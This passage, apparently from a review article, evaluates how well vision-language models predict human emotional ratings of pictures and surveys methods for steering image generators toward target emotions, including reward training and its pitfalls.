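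In a few cases, the model misread the scene, mistaking a burn around a child's mouth for food and describing a man chained to a pole as "pretending" for humour. Alrasheed and colleagues found such errors in fewer than 2% of the pictures, so they barely affect the correlation, but any one of them can cause the model to treat a distressing picture as cheerful.

### Sixteen models on three collections

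Nowicki and colleagues tested 16 models on 692 IAPS photographs, 504 NAPS photographs and the 480 generated pictures in the earlier version of LAI-GAI. Seven of the models also rated how strongly each picture would evoke each emotion. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average correlation with people's ratings. The table shows its Pearson correlations, with the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the human raters in brackets, which is not available for NAPS.

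| Scale | LAI-GAI | IAPS | NAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence (for LAI-GAI, "positive") | 0.97 (0.98) | 0.87 (0.97) | 0.93 |
| Disgust | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.86 (0.97) | 0.92 |
| Sadness | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.87 (0.97) | 0.94 |
| Joy or happiness | 0.95 (0.97) | 0.87 (0.96) | 0.93 |
| Fear | 0.93 (0.97) | 0.88 (0.95) | 0.90 |
| Anger | 0.88 (0.97) | 0.84 (0.96) | 0.84 |
| Awe | 0.75 (0.89) | – | – |
| Amusement | 0.65 (0.94) | – | – |
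| Excitement | 0.63 (0.94) | – | – |
| Surprise | – | 0.59 (0.92) | 0.82 |
| Arousal | 0.39 (0.69) | 0.58 (0.85) | 0.74 |

The model predicted valence, disgust and sadness well. Its poor predictions of amusement and excitement are more worrying, because the two halves of the human raters agreed closely about those two emotions.

The models also tended to rate emotions as stronger than people did. Across all seven models, the error averaged 0.93 points on the seven-point scales and 1.29 on the nine-point ones. *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* had earlier found the same tendency in GPT-4o's ratings of NAPS images, and the overestimate was larger for stronger emotions.

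Rewording the prompt does not reliably stop models from rating pictures too high. Nowicki and colleagues tried 13 variations on two open models. Telling the models to use the top of the scale sparingly cut Gemma 3's error on IAPS from 1.41 to 1.17 but raised Qwen 2.5's from 1.34 to 1.40. The correlations barely changed under any wording. It would be safer to have people rate a few hundred of the pictures, measure how much the model overrates those, and subtract that amount from its ratings of the rest.

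When asked to name the strongest emotion, Gemini 3 Flash was right for 86% of the NAPS photographs and 71% of those from IAPS. Happiness was the correct answer for more than half of each set, so always answering "happiness" would have scored above 50%. Across the two sets, the model identified none of the 29 photographs for which people rated anger the strongest emotion, and 5 of the 80 for which they rated surprise strongest. Yet its anger ratings correlated at 0.84 with people's. This can happen if a model gives its highest anger ratings to the photographs that anger people most, but still names another emotion, such as disgust, as the strongest.

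### Recognising the intention instead of the reaction

On LAI-GAI, Gemini 3 Flash correctly named the strongest emotion for 63% of the pictures, compared with 70% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nowicki and colleagues suggest that models that reason before answering may overanalyze simple pictures, though they didn't test this.

The model's errors suggest another explanation. The table compares three counts for the pleasant emotions other than craving. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Nowicki and colleagues published.

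| Emotion | Pictures meant to evoke it | Rated highest by people | Chosen by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | About 40 | 150 | 26 |
| Amusement | About 40 | 25 | 38 |
| Attachment love | About 40 | 8 | 37 |
| Awe | About 40 | 30 | 56 |
| Excitement | About 40 | 20 | 31 |
| Nurturant love | About 40 | 14 | 66 |

For most of these emotions, the model's count is closer to the number of pictures meant to evoke the emotion than to the number for which viewers felt it most strongly. Shown a couple embracing, the model may predict "attachment love" because that is plainly the theme, while most people mainly report joy. The totals don't prove that the model predicts the intended emotion, since it could have assigned emotions to the wrong pictures and still produced the same totals. Comparing its prediction for each picture with the intended emotion would settle the question.

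If this explanation is right, anyone using such a model to look for mismatches has a serious problem. The model will rate an image as successful when it detects the emotion the author intended, even if viewers feel something else.

### Answering for younger and older viewers

A machine rater would be more useful if it could predict how a particular group will react. Ridoy and colleagues had 17 models rate all 900 OASIS photographs under four instructions, one that gave no age and three that asked the model to answer as a young, middle-aged or older adult. When the instruction gave no age, the models' valence ratings correlated closely with the human averages (median 0.89), although all 17 models exaggerated the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant photographs.

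The age instructions did not help. When told to answer as older adults, 16 of the 17 models gave lower valence ratings on average than when told to answer as young adults, by up to 0.23 points. Real older raters gave slightly higher ratings than young ones, if they differed at all. The older-adult instruction significantly increased the error in predicting the answers of people over 60 for seven models and reduced it for none.

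For single photographs, the age differences in the models' ratings barely correlated with the age differences in people's ratings. After Ridoy and colleagues removed the effect of a photograph's general pleasantness, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.09, while a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.595. Few older people had rated the photographs, but the researchers calculated that their method would detect a true correlation of 0.20 about 92% of the time, so it is unlikely to have missed a strong one.

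The models made their largest error on the 54 pleasant, mostly erotic photographs that older raters had liked more than young raters did. When answering as older adults, all 17 models shifted their ratings in the wrong direction, lowering them by 0.85 points on average.

The models' descriptions of the photographs suggest a stereotype of older people. When the models answered as older adults instead of young ones, the share of descriptions that mentioned memories rose from 3.7% to 31.8%. Words about vulnerability rose from 11.0% to 21.4%, and words about excitement fell from 15.7% to 6.4%. Describing the viewer as retired, without giving an age, changed the ratings in much the same way. The effects of age were also far more similar among the models than between the models and people.

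Telling a model to avoid stereotypes did not improve its predictions. Giving it data on how people's responses to other photographs differed by age worked better. It then predicted the direction of the age difference correctly 85% of the time on 600 new photographs. However, a simple rule based only on how pleasant people found each photograph, without a model, was right 94% of the time.

There is less evidence about younger viewers. NAPS had young raters, so telling a model to answer as a young adult should bring its ratings closer to theirs. Ridoy and colleagues gave six models that instruction, but it did not significantly reduce any model's error in valence. Nowicki and colleagues found that adding a rater's age, gender and country to the prompt generally moved two models' ratings further from people's ratings. Adding the rater's mood as well improved the match on some scales and worsened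 it on others.

### Whether the models had seen the pictures before

A model could do well on a famous collection because its training data included the pictures and their ratings. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) deliberately trained models on test questions about pictures and found that this raised their scores on those tests. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model has already seen a collection.

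Some picture collections are harder to find online than others. *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures* notes that copyright prevents its authors from sharing the original IAPS pictures, and researchers have to request NAPS. *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* concludes that the models it tested were extremely unlikely to have been trained on NAPS. That may be too confident, since restricted pictures can still appear in articles and slides.

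A comparison by Ridoy and colleagues is stronger evidence against memorisation. Anyone can download OASIS with its ratings, so memorisation should raise models' scores most on that dataset. But the same six models reached a median correlation of 0.90 on OASIS and 0.89 on 450 NAPS photographs. Memorised ratings can't explain much of the OASIS result unless the NAPS ratings leaked just as thoroughly.

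Memorisation is not a problem with the EmoGenie pictures, because the team made them for the study and had not yet released them. Correlations for valence were lower on these pictures, but the models were small and the scores came from the two-word method, so the drop is weak evidence about memorisation. A better test would be to mirror or slightly crop well-known photographs. This should barely change people's ratings, or those of a model that judges the picture rather than relying on memory.

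### How far human disagreement limits the score

Average human ratings contain noise, so even a perfect model could not match them exactly. Nowicki and colleagues treat the correlation between two halves of the raters as the highest score a model could reach. For arousal on LAI-GAI, that maximum is 0.69. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.39, which they report as 56% of the maximum.

The true limit is higher. Each half has only half the raters, so both averages are noisier than the full average that the model has to predict, and a perfect model would add no noise of its own. If the two halves correlate at $h$, a perfect predictor would correlate with the full average at

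$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{1+h}}.$$

With $h = 0.69$, the limit is 0.90, so the model reached about 43% of it. For arousal on IAPS, the correction lowers this percentage from 68% to 60%. It makes little difference for valence or disgust, where $h$ is close to 1. Disagreement among people therefore explains much less of the models' poor performance on arousal than the published percentages imply.

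The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how many people's ratings it would take to match a machine's predictions. Assuming 60 raters per picture, Gemini 3 Flash predicts arousal about as well as the average rating of three people on both LAI-GAI and IAPS. For valence, it matches the average of around a dozen people on LAI-GAI but only about three on IAPS. LAI-GAI consists of pictures chosen because they clearly fitted one emotion, so the IAPS figure may be a better guide to the mixed results of everyday prompts. These comparisons ignore the model's tendency to overrate, which would have to be corrected separately.

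Viewers' valence ratings of the same OASIS image vary so widely that a machine that perfectly predicted every image's average would still typically miss an individual viewer's rating by about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale. This estimate assumes that the ratings follow a bell curve.

Repeated answers from a model don't show how much viewers differ. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each rated the NAPS photographs ten times, their ratings varied significantly less than people's. The models' ratings resembled one person's repeated answers more than answers from different people.

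GPT-4o's errors were also larger for photographs that people disagreed about. The correlation between human disagreement and the model's error was 0.69 for named emotions but only 0.23 for valence, arousal and the urge to approach or avoid. The higher figure may be partly an artefact. If a photograph of a chair makes nobody angry, the ratings from people and the model will all be 1 for anger, so disagreement and error are both low. Scales with a neutral midpoint are less affected by this problem.

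### Ranking generators and judging one picture

Ranking generators is easier than judging a picture because many errors average out. Suppose a machine rater recognises 85% of the pictures that evoke the intended emotion but also passes 25% of those that don't. If one generator truly succeeds 60% of the time and another 77%, roughly the range in EmoGenie, the machine will report

$$0.85 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.61 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.85 \times 0.77 + 0.25 \times 0.23 = 0.71.$$

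The gap shrinks from 17 points to 10, but the generators are still ranked correctly. With 400 pictures from each generator, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a gap of 10 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rates were 75% and 77%, the reported gap would be about 1 point, and detecting it reliably would take more than 10,000 pictures from each generator.

More pictures won't help if the rater's error rates differ between generators. Suppose the rater passes 35% of the failures from a generator with a glossy style, but 25% of those from a plainer one. If the glossy generator succeeds 70% of the time and the plainer one 73%, their measured success rates will be 70% and 69%, which puts them in the wrong order. People would have to rate a sample from each generator to rule this out. Xing and colleagues could test EmoProbe directly by comparing its ranking of their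 eight generators with the human ranking, but they don't report doing so.

A machine rater is good enough to rank generators when the differences between them are large, there are hundreds of pictures from each, and a sample of human ratings shows that the rater's error rate is similar for all of them. The rater should also score something machines predict well, such as valence or disgust. Current results don't support rankings by arousal, and rankings that depend on fine distinctions between pleasant emotions look risky too.

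For one picture, nothing averages out. If a machine's ratings have a Pearson correlation of $r$ with people's, and it has no steady bias, the typical error that remains is

$$s\sqrt{1 - r^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the human averages across pictures. For EmoProbe, $r$ is 0.855 for valence, which leaves an error of about 52% of $s$. For arousal, $r$ is 0.499 and the error is 87% of $s$, so the machine's score is only slightly better than assuming that the picture is average. Asked to compare two pictures for arousal, EmoProbe was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

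A valence score can still help someone discard the obviously wrong images from a hundred drafts. It can't show that the remaining picture will make readers feel tender rather than just pleased, or that the model hasn't mistaken a burn for food. Asking five people what that picture makes them feel would take a few minutes and would also show whether they agree.

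## Methods that steer generation towards a target emotion

A user whose picture conveys the wrong emotion can reword the prompt and try again. Researchers have automated this step and built systems that alter the encoded prompt or retrain the generator. Nearly all of these systems use a machine rater, either in training or to show that they work, so errors in machine raters affect the results.

### Rewriting the prompt

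The simplest method changes the prompt and leaves the generator as it is. A language model takes the prompt and the target emotion and adds details that a picture can show. For sadness, "a park bench" might become "an empty park bench in the rain, with a child's glove on the seat".

*EmotiCrafter* (Dang, He and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with its own system. GPT-4 rewrote prompts to fit target values for valence and arousal, each from −3 to 3, and SDXL made the pictures. A program estimated the valence and arousal of 3,300 pictures per method. Twenty students also ranked pictures in sets of five, in which one of the two values varied, and estimated the values.

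| Measure | GPT-4 rewriting | EmotiCrafter |
|---|---|---|
| Valence error, program | 1.517 | 1.510 |
| Arousal error, program | 1.860 | 1.828 |
| Valence error, students | 1.229 | 0.692 |
| Arousal error, students | 2.029 | 1.327 |
| Valence order, students (Kendall's τ) | 0.584 | 0.887 |
| Arousal order, students (Kendall's τ) | 0.165 | 0.759 |

Kendall's τ is 1 for the correct order and about 0 for a random one. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the correct order is $(1+\tau)/2$. For arousal, that share is 58% for GPT-4 rewriting and 88% for EmotiCrafter.

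The program rated the two methods almost equal, but the students found rewriting clearly worse. One reason may be that GPT-4 writes a new description for each setting, so the scene can change abruptly between neighbouring values. Such changes make five pictures hard to put in order, but they don't affect a program that scores each picture separately.

A newer language model did little better at conveying named emotions. In *EmoScene*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite requests for Mikels's eight emotions. The share of pictures that a classifier assigned to the intended emotion rose from 71% to 71.75% with SDXL and from 73.25% to 74% with FLUX.1. Each gain amounts to three pictures out of 400. Yang, Luo and Huang (2025) suggest in *EmoCtrl* that rewriting may fail because language models tend to add abstract phrases such as "evoking fear", or a simple facial expression, instead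 of something frightening.

Rewriting prompts seems to work better when the language model receives the generated images as input. In *EmoFeedback²* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a generator makes eight pictures, and a vision-language model picks those closest to and furthest from the target emotion. It then describes how they differ, suggests improvements and rewrites the prompt for the next round. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this cut the valence error by 39% and the arousal error by a third, as measured by a separate program. Each extra round takes about 20 seconds. Some of the gain could come from choosing among several pictures, as it does when people choose by hand.

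### Two early methods

Ibarrola, Lulham and Grace (2023), in *Affect-Conditioned Image Generation*, trained a small network to predict valence, arousal and dominance from CLIP's numbers. It learned from people's ratings of 13,913 words and 1,194 photographs. The researchers added it to two older generators that adjust a picture repeatedly until it matches the prompt. The combined system minimised

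$$L = L_{\text{prompt}} + \lambda \left\| A(x) - v_0 \right\|^2,$$

where $L_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how badly the picture $x$ fits the prompt, $A(x)$ is its predicted emotion, $v_0$ is the target, and $\lambda$ sets how much the emotion counts.

Twenty-seven people compared pictures generated for high and low values. They could tell which felt happier and which felt calmer, but not which made them feel more in control. Some found it hard to understand what being "in control" of an image meant. In a version for Stable Diffusion, which the researchers didn't test on viewers, high dominance turned "an elephant" into a toy or a cartoon. This change may make viewers feel less overpowered, but it is unsuitable for users who want a real elephant.

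EmoGen takes only an emotion category and chooses the subject itself. Its training combines two errors:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{noise}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{content}}.$$

$L_{\text{noise}}$ is the usual noise-prediction error, and $L_{\text{content}}$ measures how badly the learned representation matches the object or scene in the training picture. The weight $\alpha$ is higher for content strongly associated with the emotion. EmoGen therefore learns mainly to show cemeteries from a sad picture of a cemetery, but learns more about colour and texture from a sad picture of a tree.

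A classifier assigned 76.25% of EmoGen's pictures to the intended emotion, compared with 70.77% for plain Stable Diffusion. Fourteen people chose the intended emotion for EmoGen's pictures 82.14% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 112 answers, so chance could explain the six-point difference between people and the classifier. Yang and colleagues warn against relying on the classifier alone, because it could sort pictures from competing methods into eight classes even when those pictures didn't match how people understand the emotions.

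### How EmotiCrafter changes the encoded prompt

EmotiCrafter accepts an ordinary prompt along with numbers for valence and arousal. Dang, He and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. They collected 39,843 pictures with human ratings of valence and arousal.
2. GPT-4 wrote a neutral description and an emotional description of each picture, and crowd workers checked them.
3. SDXL's text encoder turned both descriptions into lists of numbers, called features.
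4. A network received the neutral features and the two ratings, and learned to predict how the features should change.

When someone uses the system, it adds the predicted change to the features of their prompt and passes the result to SDXL, whose weights stay the same.

The training target exaggerates the difference between the two descriptions:

$$f_{\text{target}} = f_n + 1.5\,(f_e - f_n),$$

where $f_n$ stands for the neutral features and $f_e$ for the emotional ones. If $\hat f$ is the network's prediction, training minimises the average of

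$$\frac{1}{d(v,a)} \left\| \hat f - f_{\text{target}} \right\|^2.$$

Here $d(v,a)$ measures how common that combination of valence and arousal is in the training data. Dividing by it gives more weight to rare combinations, such as very unpleasant but calm.

For example, the prompt "a street with shops and a few pedestrians" can be given a valence of 2 and then −2, with arousal at 0. In a simplified case, one feature measures how sunny a description is, and its value is 0.2 for the neutral prompt. If a cheerful description scores 0.6, the target is $0.2 + 1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. If a gloomy one scores −0.2, the target is $0.2 - 1.5 \times 0.4 = -0.4$. Real features are not this easy to interpret, but the network learns to shift them in the same way. The first picture might show sunlit shop windows and people chatting, and the second closed shutters under a grey sky. If the second also shows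 only one person, the system has changed the content of the prompt, which asked for a few pedestrians.

EmotiCrafter is trained without evaluating any generated pictures. The training teaches the network to imitate exaggerated versions of GPT-4's emotional descriptions, which may help explain why the program found so little difference between EmotiCrafter and GPT-4 rewriting.

The program's errors look poor against a simple baseline. Later papers that use the same test give the five target values as −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3. If the program had rated every picture as exactly neutral, the average error would have been

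$$\frac{3 + 1.5 + 0 + 1.5 + 3}{5} = 1.8.$$

EmotiCrafter's arousal error of 1.828 is no better than this. The program used to measure arousal may cause part of the error, since predictors often give scores near the middle of the scale. But He and colleagues used a different program and found a correlation of only 0.138 between the arousal they requested from EmotiCrafter and the arousal that program measured. For valence, the correlation was 0.701.

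The students' results were much better, but the students had an easier task because they compared five pictures side by side and knew that one quality varied. In a study by Shu and colleagues, 20 people rated pictures in random order without seeing the requested values. The average rating rose with the requested value in 71% of neighbouring pairs for valence and 67% for arousal, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. EmotiCrafter therefore seems to have some control over arousal, though less than the students' results suggest.

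Other systems change the generator as well as its input. CoEmoGen adds small sets of trainable weights to Stable Diffusion. According to He and colleagues, one set is for pleasant emotions, one is for unpleasant emotions, and eight are for individual emotions. CoEmoGen can target a named emotion but has no setting for making an image slightly more pleasant. UniEmo combines emotion recognition and generation, so that what it learns from one task can help with the other.

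### EmoScene and AffectCtrl

EmoScene contains 1.2 million photographs and artworks from more than 300 kinds of scenes. Two vision-language models, Qwen2.5 and InternVL3-8B, assigned each picture an emotion and rated its valence, arousal and dominance. Ordinary image processing measured brightness, saturation and other visual properties. People checked a random sample of 30,519 pictures. As with EmoSet, they saw a proposed label and answered yes or no, and they agreed with 91.22% of the emotion labels.

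He and colleagues used the dataset to train AffectCtrl, which adds learned changes to the encoded prompt of a frozen generator. It has a separate change for each of five settings:

$$E' = E_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \Delta_k.$$

$E_0$ is the encoded prompt, and $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_5$ are the changes for valence, arousal, dominance, brightness and saturation. The network learned these changes from pairs of prompts that began with the same words, where one prompt then added emotional and visual cues. A second version of AffectCtrl takes an emotion category as input, as EmoGen does.

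A classifier built on CLIP and trained on other pictures from EmoSet and EmoScene assigned 343 of the category version's 400 pictures (85.75%) to the intended category, compared with 80.25% for EmoGen. For the five settings, the correlations between the requested and measured values ranged from 0.673 for arousal to 0.765 for valence. Another program estimated valence, arousal and dominance, while brightness and saturation were measured directly from the pixels. No person judged the pictures for any of these figures.

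He and colleagues also ran studies with people. In one, three raters saw 160 pairs of pictures, one from AffectCtrl and one from EmoGen, and chose the picture in each pair that better expressed a stated emotion. The table compares their votes with the classifier's results.

| Emotion | EmoGen, classifier (%) | AffectCtrl, classifier (%) | Human votes for AffectCtrl (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 96 | 90 | 70.0 |
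| Anger | 42 | 38 | 86.4 |
| Awe | 90 | 98 | 83.3 |
| Contentment | 78 | 96 | 88.3 |
| Disgust | 86 | 98 | 86.7 |
| Excitement | 92 | 82 | 15.0 |
| Fear | 74 | 92 | 88.1 |
| Sadness | 84 | 92 | 80.0 |

People and the classifier favoured the same system for six of the eight emotions. The exceptions were amusement and anger, where the classifier's results for the two systems differed by only three and two pictures out of 50, respectively. For anger, people strongly preferred AffectCtrl's pictures, although the classifier recognised anger in only 19 of the 50. The classifier may be bad at recognising anger, or the raters may have been choosing the better of two weak pictures, since a vote between two pictures can't show whether either would make someone angry.

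In another study, four raters judged whether 100 pictures matched a requested setting. They accepted 76% for valence, 73% for arousal and 59.5% for dominance. The program had measured almost equal control over valence and dominance, with correlations of 0.765 and 0.756, so it seems to have detected changes in dominance that people often missed. However, the raters accepted only 65% for brightness, which a computer can measure exactly, so some rejections may reflect uncertainty about how strong the effect should be. The differences are also imprecise, with 20 pictures per setting.

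### Emotion scores as rewards

A generator can also learn from the scores a machine rater gives its pictures. Human scores would be impractical because training requires so many. Shu and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with batches of 16, or at least 16,000 pictures. Having fifteen people rate each picture would require at least 240,000 judgments.

Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Emotional Alignment and Semantic Consistency in Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, use the distance between the target and the predicted emotion:

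$$R = -\sqrt{(\hat v - v)^2 + (\hat a - a)^2}.$$

Here $v$ and $a$ are the requested valence and arousal, and $\hat v$ and $\hat a$ are the machine's estimates. A perfect match scores 0, and larger errors give lower scores.

The generator makes a group of pictures for the same prompt and target. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each picture's score with the group's average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

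$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If four pictures score −1, −2, −2 and −3, their relative scores are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the denoising steps that led to the first picture more likely and those that led to the last one less likely. It then repeats the process with new pictures.

EmoCtrl trains its generator with a reward that combines an emotion classifier's output with PickScore, a model of general human preferences. The classifier estimates the probability of each of Mikels's eight emotions. Probability on the target emotion raises the reward, as does probability on other emotions of the same kind, pleasant or unpleasant. Probability on emotions of the opposite kind lowers it. If the target is fear and the classifier gives 50% to fear, 40% to sadness and 10% to awe, the sadness also raises the reward because it is unpleasant, like fear. This helps early in training,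 when few pictures match the target, but it could also lead the generator to produce sad pictures instead of frightening ones.

EmoFeedback² trains a vision-language model on human ratings and uses it to reward Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A different program and 20 people in a blinded study then grade the pictures, so readers can check whether the improvement carries over to viewers.

The program measured an arousal error 32% lower than that of Qwen-Image, a strong general model, on each of two test sets. Viewers' ratings, which covered prompts drawn from the test sets, showed a smaller reduction of 20%. For valence, the program measured reductions of 48% on one set and 17% on the other, and the viewers' ratings showed a reduction of 33%. These results include the effects of both the reward training and the repeated prompt rewriting, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

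Some of the improvement may not require an emotion score. When Shu and colleagues replaced their emotion rater with PickScore, the valence error was 0.617, compared with 0.510 for the full system and 1.118 for the original generator. PickScore doesn't estimate valence or arousal, but it gives higher scores to pictures that match their prompts, and the training prompts already described the emotion.

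Similar work has begun on video. *EmoReward* (2026) proposes a way to recalibrate the reward while a generator of emotional videos learns from it.

### When the same program trains and grades

Dang, Wang and colleagues used the same frozen program to reward their generator and to measure the result. This is risky because the generator can learn the program's mistakes. If the program associates bright colours with happiness, the generator can raise its score by making its images brighter, whether or not viewers feel happier.

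If a program's scores correlate at $r$ with people's average ratings, choosing pictures that the program scores one standard deviation higher should raise people's ratings by roughly $r$ standard deviations. EmoProbe's correlation for arousal is about 0.5, so people would see only about half the improvement. Training could do worse than choosing pictures this way, because it can produce unusual pictures on which the program is less accurate than it was in testing.

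Dang, Wang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the reward. They also tested an "anchor", a penalty that keeps each picture similar to a neutral version made from the same prompt and noise. In the table below, CLIPScore measures how well a picture fits its prompt. The last column gives people's average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the picture reflected the target emotion. People rated only two of the versions.

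| Version | Valence error | Arousal error | CLIPScore | People's emotion rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.609 | 1.846 | 26.8 | – |
| Anchor only | 1.174 | 1.652 | 29.2 | – |
| Reward only | 1.097 | 1.375 | 28.6 | 4.15 |
| Reward and anchor | 1.132 | 1.492 | 30.2 | 4.32 |

The version trained only on the reward conveyed the target emotions best by the program's measure, but the 30 raters preferred the version with the anchor. Training on the reward alone may have led the generator to raise its score in ways that people didn't value. But the raters also saw the prompt, so they may have given a picture a lower emotion rating because it was missing the cat they expected. The study also used only ten prompts, so the difference of 0.17 points might not hold for others.

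The table gives another reason to doubt the reward. The anchor contains no target emotion, yet on its own it produced most of the improvement in valence and about half of that in arousal. That's hard to explain, because making every picture more neutral should push the errors towards 1.8. Perhaps the additional training improved the system in some more general way. With SDXL, adding the reward left the errors almost unchanged.

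AffectCtrl uses different networks to train and grade its generator, but its classifier and generator both learned partly from labels from the same source. If the vision-language models that labelled EmoScene wrongly labelled gloomy forests as frightening, the generator could learn to draw gloomy forests for fear and the classifier could learn to classify them as frightening. A classifier trained on labels from another source would be a better test.

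The most useful check would be to track viewers' reactions during training. In the study by Dang, Wang and colleagues, the reward rose steadily while the match to the prompt declined slightly. Researchers could save the generator at ten points during training, generate pictures from the same prompts each time, and have people rate them without seeing the target emotions. If the reward kept rising after people's ratings levelled off, the researchers would know when to stop training.

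### Lost content and clichés

A system can make a picture more emotional by changing its subject. When Dang, Wang and colleagues asked EmotiCrafter for "a sunny meadow" with very high valence and arousal, it produced a picture of a festival. At the opposite extreme, it showed the meadow at night. For a prompt about a boy reading a comic book under a tree, it replaced the comic with a smartphone at some settings, and at one it replaced the boy with a cat.

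Dang, He and colleagues acknowledge that EmotiCrafter often adds people and sometimes shifts the meaning of a prompt. They attribute the extra people to a shortage of scenes without people in the training data, and suggest adding a content-preserving term to the loss. The anchor does something similar and seems to help. People rated the match between picture and prompt 4.45 out of 5 for the version with both reward and anchor, 3.58 for the version without the anchor and 2.72 for EmotiCrafter.

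Keeping the content fixed also makes it harder to convey the emotion. He and colleagues trained their own copy of EmoCtrl and used it to depict 50 neutral subjects with each of eight emotions. Their classifier detected the intended emotion in 42% of the pictures, about half of AffectCtrl's 85.75%. The comparison isn't direct, because the original developers hadn't released their trained weights and the copy may have been worse. But AffectCtrl's category version could show litter for disgust and mountains for awe, rather than having to make the same building convey both.

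Users differ in whether they need specific content as well as the target emotion. Someone decorating a waiting room may accept any calming picture, but an author illustrating a particular scene can't accept one in which the boy has become a cat. A high emotion score is of little use to that author without a content score.

Steering can also lead to clichés. In EmoScene's real pictures, brightness is only weakly related to valence, with a correlation of 0.18 after accounting for the source and type of scene. But when He and colleagues raised the requested valence in AffectCtrl and held the other settings at neutral, requested valence correlated at 0.77 with the brightness of the resulting pictures and at 0.71 with their saturation. AffectCtrl therefore appears to make pictures more pleasant largely by making them brighter and more colourful.

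He et al. emphasise that the links between appearance and emotion are tendencies, not rules. They point to dark but pleasant pictures in EmoScene, such as fireworks and a candlelit dinner, and to bright pictures that convey sadness. In a sample of 297 scenes that went against the usual associations, people agreed with 85% of the emotion labels. This is good evidence that the labels don't merely record brightness, but AffectCtrl could still have learned the common pattern and ignored the exceptions. A simple test would be to ask it for a pleasant candlelit dinner at high valence and check whether the room stays dark.

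### The risk of manipulation

A tool that can make the same scene more frightening or more appealing could help someone mislead people. For example, a campaign might show each voter the most alarming version of a street, and each version could look like an ordinary photograph. He et al. discourage manipulative or deceptive uses of EmoScene and plan a usage policy that prohibits targeted persuasion and harassment.

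Such a policy may deter companies and universities, but it can't do much about someone who builds a similar system. Training EmotiCrafter took less than eight hours on two high-end graphics processors, and the reward training by Dang, Wang and colleagues took about twelve hours. The line between ordinary advertising and targeted persuasion is also unclear, since advertisers have always chosen pictures for their emotional effect.

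The danger is limited for now because people in these studies observed weak control and because machine raters are poor at predicting how different groups will react. But a manipulator wouldn't need an accurate emotion rater, since the same training method works with any score, including how often people click on a picture or donate after seeing it.
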